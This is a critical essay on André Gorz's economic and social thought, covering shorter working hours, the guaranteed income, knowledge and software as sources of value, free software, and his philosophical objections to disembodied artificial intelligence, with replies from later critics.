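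These figures are too high on his own assumptions. A quantity that shrinks by 2 per cent a year loses 18 per cent in ten years and 26 per cent in fifteen. Gorz seems to have calculated growth of 2 per cent a year instead, which gives 22 and 35 per cent. With the same number of people sharing the work, the 1,600-hour year would have fallen to about 1,180 hours after fifteen years and reached the 1,000 he promised after 23 years.

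The larger error was empirical. The economist Denis Clerc and the sociologist Dominique Méda, whose figures Castel repeats, found that the number of jobs in the European Union rose by 16 per cent between 1997 and 2007, the decade in which Gorz's fifteen years ended. For France, Castel gives an increase of nearly a million jobs, or 17 per cent. These two French figures cannot both be right, because a million jobs would be a 17 per cent increase only if France had started with about six million, and it had far more.

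Gorz had predicted fewer hours of work, not fewer jobs, and total hours can fall while jobs increase if each person works less. But for total hours to fall by a third while jobs rose by 16 per cent, the average working year would have had to drop from 1,600 hours to about 920, and no such drop happened. France has several million more people in work today than in 1986, and although it has cut the legal working week to 35 hours, a full-time year there is still about 1,600 hours.

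Fourel and Gollain defend Gorz by noting that his critics wrote before the 2008 financial crisis, after which unemployment rose sharply and jobs became less secure. This is weak support, because a banking crisis can destroy jobs without machines replacing anyone. Gorz was more accurate about the quality of employment. According to Granter and Aroles, close to half of all jobs in Europe today are non-standard. But he still exaggerated the decline, citing a German study that expected only a quarter of the workforce to have secure, skilled jobs within about ten years. Castel found that more than half of French jobs were still of the "classic" kind.

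### Why he changed his mind about a guaranteed income

Gorz had argued for an income for life since 1983, but until the mid-1990s he insisted that people must do some work for it, however little. In *Critique of Economic Reason* he rejected an unconditional income, partly because he thought a job done for strangers gives a person a standing that no husband, father or village can take away. He believed this was why women and farmers' children so often wanted even dull jobs. He wrote of society, "If it asks nothing of me, it rejects me", and argued that paying people without asking for anything in return would deny them this standing.

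He also feared that employers would exploit such payments. Under the Speenhamland system of 1795, English parishes guaranteed the rural poor an income tied to the price of bread. According to Gorz, landowners responded by replacing their permanent labourers with men they hired for the harvest and then left the parish to support. He worried too that politicians might treat the payment as a wage for women to stay at home.

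The duty he proposed was mild. People who fell badly behind with their hours would get one or two computer-generated warning letters, then lose the second cheque until they caught up. He compared it to the limit on an overdraft.

In *Misères du présent, richesse du possible* (1997) he dropped the duty to work. He had been talking to supporters of an unconditional income, and the philosopher Jean-Marie Vincent had persuaded him to go back to a passage in the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of 1857–58. Marx argues there that as industry advances, wealth depends less on how long people work and more on the general state of science and its use in production. Workers come to supervise a process they used to carry out by hand. The knowledge society has built up, which Marx calls the "general intellect", becomes the main productive force. Hours of labour are then a poor measure of wealth, but capitalists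 go on using them as the measure because their profits depend on doing so.

Gorz had known these notebooks for thirty years and had cited them to support quite different conclusions. He now saw in them a problem with his own quota. Firms increasingly wanted imagination, judgement and an ability to get on with others, which people acquire over a whole life, mostly outside the firm. If so, nobody can count the hours a person has contributed, and a duty to work 20,000 of them has no clear meaning.

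He had made the same observation in 1988, half as a joke: the computer designer Seymour Cray got ideas while digging tunnels with a spade, so perhaps the digging was part of his job. At the time, Gorz concluded only that skilled people should spend fewer hours at the office. By 1997 he had concluded that income should not depend on work at all. He wanted the payment to let people develop as individuals, whether or not anyone else benefited. As Fourel and Gollain stress, it was not meant to pay them for being useful in some broader sense.

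The new book was also harsher about employment in general. Gorz wrote that work now had only a "phantom centrality", like an amputated limb that still hurts. *Labour and the death of work*, in Times Higher Education, quotes the sentence "Wage-labour has to disappear and, with it, capitalism".

Castel, who admired Gorz and also wanted shorter hours, thought he was badly wrong to write as if labour were still a mere commodity. Wage-earners of the 1960s had labour law, health insurance and pensions. In Castel's view, the rights that unions and governments had attached to the job made these workers so much better off than the proletarians of early industry that the difference was almost one of kind.

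Castel had two objections to the income itself. Gorz insisted that it be "sufficient", which Castel took to mean at least the minimum wage. But France had trouble finding two billion euros for a benefit worth less than half the minimum wage, and a sufficient income for everybody would cost tens or hundreds of billions. Castel also warned that an income unrelated to work would break the link between employment and social protection, and give employers a reserve of people, already half supported by the state, whom they could hire for very little.

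Gorz could have answered the second objection by stressing that the income had to be "sufficient", since people who can live decently without a job can refuse a bad one. But if Castel is right that governments will never pay more than a pittance, the result would be another Speenhamland, as Gorz himself had warned. Castel recalled agreeing entirely with an article against such schemes that Gorz had published as late as 1994.

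The argument from the *Grundrisse* also has a gap, because it doesn't apply to jobs such as cleaning, where hours are easy to count even if a programmer's are not. Castel observes that such jobs, along with new forms of Taylorism, had multiplied in the supposed age of knowledge. Somebody still has to do them, and in 1988 Gorz wanted everyone to take a turn. In 1997 he still wanted to share the work out, but he had given up the only means he had proposed of making people accept a share.

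## What did he conclude about knowledge, computers and artificial intelligence?

By 1997 Gorz believed that firms depended more and more on imagination and judgement, which nobody can measure in hours. In his last book of theory, *L'immatériel* (2003), he asked whether capitalism could survive on such a resource. He thought it could, for a while, if companies made knowledge artificially scarce. In the final chapter he criticized the scientists who hoped to build an intelligence that needed no human body.

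### Grammar and speech

French has two words for knowledge, and Gorz gives them separate meanings. *Connaissance* is formal knowledge, the rules, formulas and procedures that people can record, copy and teach. *Savoir* is lived know-how, which people pick up by practice and which exists only while someone is using it. In his example, a person who studies only the grammar of a language will not be able to speak it, but one who learns to speak it first can work out the grammar later fairly easily. He adds that people have really learned *savoir* when they have forgotten that they ever had to learn it.

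Taylorist employers had no use for *savoir*. They stripped workers of the skills they arrived with and made them keep pace with a machine. Gorz thought that employers now hired people for the quickness and talent for cooperation they had developed through team sports, arguments, music and amateur theatre, but paid nothing for the years it took to acquire them. He quotes Norbert Bensel, head of human resources at the carmaker Daimler-Chrysler, who called these employees entrepreneurs and told a Berlin congress in 2001 that firms would judge staff by their results, and less and less by hours of attendance.

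Gorz found the word ominous. A worker who is her own business has to train, insure and sell herself, and no part of her life is free from work. He cites Volkswagen's offer to keep a new plant with 5,000 jobs in the country if the union exempted it from the company agreement, which set an average week of 28.8 hours. The workers would get 5,000 marks a month for a fixed output, however long it took.

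He called this kind of work "immaterial". The economist Jean-Marie Harribey (2026), in *Gorz contre lui-même ?*, a review of a new edition of the book, objects that although a service may be immaterial, the work of providing it never is, because it always takes physical and mental energy. Gorz granted that most work was still material, but he meant that the profits had moved elsewhere.

### Why a program has a price

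Suppose a program costs €2 million to write and one cent to copy, and 100,000 people want it. If each paid €20, they would cover the cost of writing it. But a rival free to copy the program spends only one cent per copy and can sell it for two. The author would have to match that price and would then earn €1,000 towards the €2 million. The price stays at €20 only if a patent, copyright, licence or technical lock stops the rival.

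Gorz took this argument from the economist Enzo Rullani, who held that knowledge has exchange value only as long as someone can limit its spread. Rullani thought such limits were always temporary, because competitors learn to imitate or reinvent what they are not allowed to copy.

Drug companies had faced similar costs since about 1880, when Carl Duisberg reorganised research at Bayer on the model of a factory. Medicines are expensive to develop but cheap to manufacture. Gorz thought software was different because it also does work. If the program in the example saves each user ten hours of paid work a year, it saves a million hours annually, while writing it took only 40,000 hours, assuming labour at €50 an hour. By "value" Gorz meant exchange value, which Marx derived from labour, so by his reckoning software destroys far more value than it creates. Firms pay out less in wages, customers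 have less to spend, and some goods become so cheap to make that they might as well be free. Gorz described this new system, which economists were calling cognitive capitalism, as the crisis of capitalism.

Gorz argued that firms can escape for a time by selling something that nobody else may copy, such as a name. Nike, in his account, owned no factories or machines. It bought shoes cheaply from subcontractors, put its brand on them and took in $4 billion a year in the United States. Microsoft spent about a third of its revenue on advertising and marketing, as much as it spent on developing and making its products. Investors tried to put a price on assets like these in the late 1990s, and Gorz took the stock market crash that began in 2000 as a sign that they couldn't. He also thought it very likely that within twenty years governments would issue a special short-lived currency so that people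 could keep buying what machines produced, but that period has passed and no economy runs on such a currency.

Harribey accepts that knowledge has become a major productive force but rejects Gorz's claims about value. He argues that spreading a fixed cost over many copies is ordinary amortisation, which accountants have always applied to machines. In the example, the writing costs €20 a copy with 100,000 users and €1 a copy with two million, and the labour theory of value can explain both figures. He is right that this takes no new theory. But amortisation only determines what the author needs to charge. The rival can still charge two cents, so Gorz's point about restricting access still holds.

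Harribey's question about monopoly profits is harder to answer. A rent is a share of value that somebody has produced, so what are monopolists collecting if value is vanishing? Gorz's example of Nike points to Harribey's answer, because much of the company's profit came from the low-paid workers who made its shoes. Harribey adds that the number of wage-earners worldwide is still rising while productivity hardly grows any more, and neither fact fits a theory in which labour is disappearing.

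He also asks where the money for a guaranteed income would come from if it supports activities that produce nothing to sell. This is a little unfair, since Gorz wanted to shrink paid production and did not expect it to disappear at once, but the objection gets stronger as paid production shrinks.

### Free software

If only restrictions keep up the price of knowledge, people who refuse to restrict it threaten the whole system of selling it. Gorz found such people among the developers of free software, such as the operating system Linux, which anyone may use, alter and pass on.

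A factory owner has power over his workers because he owns machines they cannot copy, but they can copy a program, which usually gets better as more people use and correct it. The developers also worked as Gorz had long wanted everyone to work. They chose their own tasks, coordinated without a boss and did it for pleasure and the respect of their peers. Stefan Merten, who founded a website about an economy beyond money, told an interviewer that contributors supply what they like and take what they need, with no duty to give anything back. Gorz called this "really existing anarcho-communism", a phrase he took from the writer Richard Barbrook. In a text that appeared in Italian as *Il comunismo della conoscenza*, he argued that nobody can turn knowledge into private property without damaging its usefulness.

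Programmers also had leverage that his "non-class of non-workers" of 1980 had lacked, because companies could not do without them. Gorz had been reading Peter Glotz, a German politician and writer, who believed that a growing number of skilled people were choosing to drop out of the race because they were sick of the pace. Gorz recognised his own non-workers in Glotz's description. He imagined the dissident programmers allied with the unemployed, temporary workers and landless peasants, building other ways to live inside capitalism until its institutions lost their hold. He admitted that free software was only a sketch of another world unless its practices spread.

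They did spread, but largely into companies. Google built its Android phones on Linux, and Amazon runs much of its cloud business on it. Neither firm needed to own the code to profit from it. Gorz partly foresaw this when he warned in the same book that firms need not own knowledge as long as they control the means of access to it, above all the internet.

### Intelligence without a body

Gorz begins the final chapter by defining intelligence as a set of faculties, including learning, judging, reasoning, remembering, imagining and coping with the unexpected. These faculties cannot be separated from one another or reduced to one, and they develop and have meaning only in a being that wants something. A newborn child's intelligence, for example, grows out of its efforts to get food, warmth and affection. Without needs and feelings, Gorz argues, only analysis, calculation and memory remain.

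Gorz again draws on Sartre here, citing *Being and Nothingness*. The young Gorz had valued the gap between a person and the facts about him, because it left people free to choose. At eighty he traced that gap to the body and its needs.

He blamed the opposite view on the habit of treating nature as mathematics, which the philosopher Edmund Husserl had criticised in 1936. Scientists who think this way treat whatever they can calculate as real and set lived experience aside. George Boole argued in 1854 that the laws of thought were mathematical. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon got a computer to prove a theorem from Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. The founders of artificial intelligence then concluded that the mind was a kind of program, and one of them, Marvin Minsky, called the brain a "meat machine".

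Gorz objected that proponents of artificial intelligence never asked who chooses the problem. A program can solve what somebody has already spelled out for it, but someone must first decide that the problem is worth solving and notice when it no longer is. He thought nobody could write this ability into software, because the brain is a living organ of a living body and keeps reprogramming itself, unlike a collection of finished programs.

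Gorz's claims about what machines can do have aged badly. He thought that programs could not interpret anything people hadn't defined for them unambiguously, tell what matters from what doesn't, or change course when something unforeseen happens. The systems of late 2026 do all three, though people still set most of their ultimate goals. He also claimed that nothing can *mean* anything to a being without a body or needs, and a machine could pass every test of performance without refuting this.

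Gorz thought the enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had refuted themselves. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed to save human minds from death by copying them into computers. But when he tried to picture a mind without a body, he ended up with something like cosmic radiation, spreading through the universe with no desires and no history. According to Gorz, this is why researchers moved on to artificial life, the attempt to build systems that grow, repair themselves and reproduce, since an intelligence needs a body to learn anything. This account oversimplifies the history, because Gorz himself traces artificial life to the mathematician John von Neumann, who died three decades before Moravec's first book on the subject.

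### "We" and the posthuman

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would have to add artificial neurons to their brains to keep up with their machines, until the artificial part predominated. Gorz expected most such predictions to prove childish fantasies, but they interested him as evidence of contempt for the body. He thought many scientists shared this contempt, and that companies could exploit it by selling replacements for what people naturally have for free.

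Gorz also distrusted Kurzweil's claim that "we" will enlarge our intelligence, because some people will design the implants and others will buy them. Someone who learns the piano changes herself by her own effort and discovers what she can do along the way, whereas buying an ability gives her what a designer imagined she would want. Gorz doubted that the implants would work, and wondered how an upgraded brain would play the piano with a boxer's hands.

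Gorz thought genetic engineering was worse, because it alters people before they can consent. He shared the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's fear that adolescents whose parents had selected their genes could never be sure that their inclinations were their own. He also agreed with the philosopher Hans Jonas that this harm can occur even if the genes have no effect, as long as the parents and the child believe they do.

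Gorz took more seriously a prediction by Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil quotes at length. Kaczynski argued that people would gradually hand over decisions to machines, without noticing, because the world would become too complex for humans to manage. At best, a tiny elite would stay in control, and it would not need everyone else. Gorz called the argument closely reasoned. He could accept it without giving up his view of intelligence, since it does not require machines to have desires.

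Harribey thinks the chapter is unjust to science. He asks whether Gorz could have written as an ecologist without the work of climate researchers, and points out that science often advances by contradicting everyday experience, as it did when astronomers put the sun at the centre. Christophe Fourel and Cédric Vilani, who wrote the preface to the 2026 edition, maintain that Gorz attacked only the misuse of science. The text gives them some support, because Gorz exempts ecology as a science that tries to understand living things in order to spare them. But he also describes "the spirit of science" as a hatred of nature and life, which is hard to reconcile with his crediting teams of scientists, in the same chapter, with showing that industrial growth was destroying the natural basis of life.

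Gorz ends the book by asking who will fight the "battle of the mind" against all this, and leaves the question open.

### Value criticism and the two exits

In his last years Gorz moved towards value criticism, the school of Marxists around Robert Kurz and Moishe Postone who attack labour, commodities and economic value themselves, not only their unequal distribution. In 2003 he was already quoting Kurz on advertising. In *Antiéconomie*, Franz Schandl traces this change through the enlarged German version of *L'immatériel* (2004) and an essay of September 2007 on the exodus from "the society of work and commodities".

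Other Marxists mostly ask who owns the factory and who gets the proceeds. Value critics argue that a factory owned by its workers still has to sell its goods and cut its costs, so the workers will end up driving themselves as the owner drove them. Gorz was receptive to this argument because he had already claimed in 1980 that whoever fills the positions of power must do what the system requires. *Le dernier Gorz et la Critique de la valeur*, an article on this change of mind, reports him saying that the school had let him see the full extent of capitalist domination. It also describes the school's most extreme thesis, that society's only real subject is capital, which goes on expanding itself for ever. As a follower of Sartre, Gorz could hardly accept all of this, because if people are not subjects, they cannot choose to leave the system.

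In a 2007 essay, Gorz declared that the exit from capitalism had already begun, and he expected it to be either civilised or barbaric. As Flipo explains it, his reasoning extended the argument of *L'immatériel*. Gorz held that industry could already make enough for everybody and that companies survived only on rents and financial bubbles. In the civilised exit, people would work in small workshops with "digital fabricators", machines that make objects from computer files, and share their designs across the world. Gorz thought this was possible, but that people would have to fight for it.

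Gorz and Dorine died together by suicide at the end of September 2007. *Ecologica*, a collection that includes the essay on the exit from capitalism, came out the following year.

The philosopher Patrick Viveret, whose work on redefining wealth Gorz had used in 2003, revived the idea in July 2026 in an article for the magazine Regards, *Trump ou « la sortie barbare du capitalisme »*. In his paraphrase, the barbaric exit is a society in which a minority controls the wealth that flows from knowledge and finance, while the majority live on handouts or at the mercy of unregulated markets. Elections and parliaments may survive in form only. Viveret sees this in Donald Trump's politics and in the power of technology magnates such as Elon Musk. He adds that artificial intelligence is starting to automate even the creative and intellectual work that Gorz had hoped would be the basis of a free society,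 a difficulty Gorz had not foreseen.

Viveret's description of the divided society is recognisable, but it is less clear that anyone has left capitalism. Musk's companies sell goods, employ people for wages and raise money from investors. A society could become much more barbaric while remaining capitalist.

### The silicon answer

Flipo criticises Gorz for not applying his ecological thinking to computers. Gorz had welcomed microelectronics in the 1980s but never examined the energy and materials it consumes. When a journalist raised the point, Gorz dismissed it, replying that silicon is abundant. Flipo connects this to Gorz's attachment to modern industry and his impatience with the greens who wanted to dismantle it.

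Silicon is abundant, but that doesn't answer the objection. Turning it into chips takes a great deal of energy and other, scarcer materials, and the finished machines need electricity to run. Harribey makes a similar point about the whole economy when he writes that no society of services exists without materials.

Gorz's answer is also odd because he had distrusted nuclear power for the central control it required. The members of a village workshop can download a design for free and make the object themselves, but they cannot make their computer's chips, which come from some of the largest and most expensive factories ever built.
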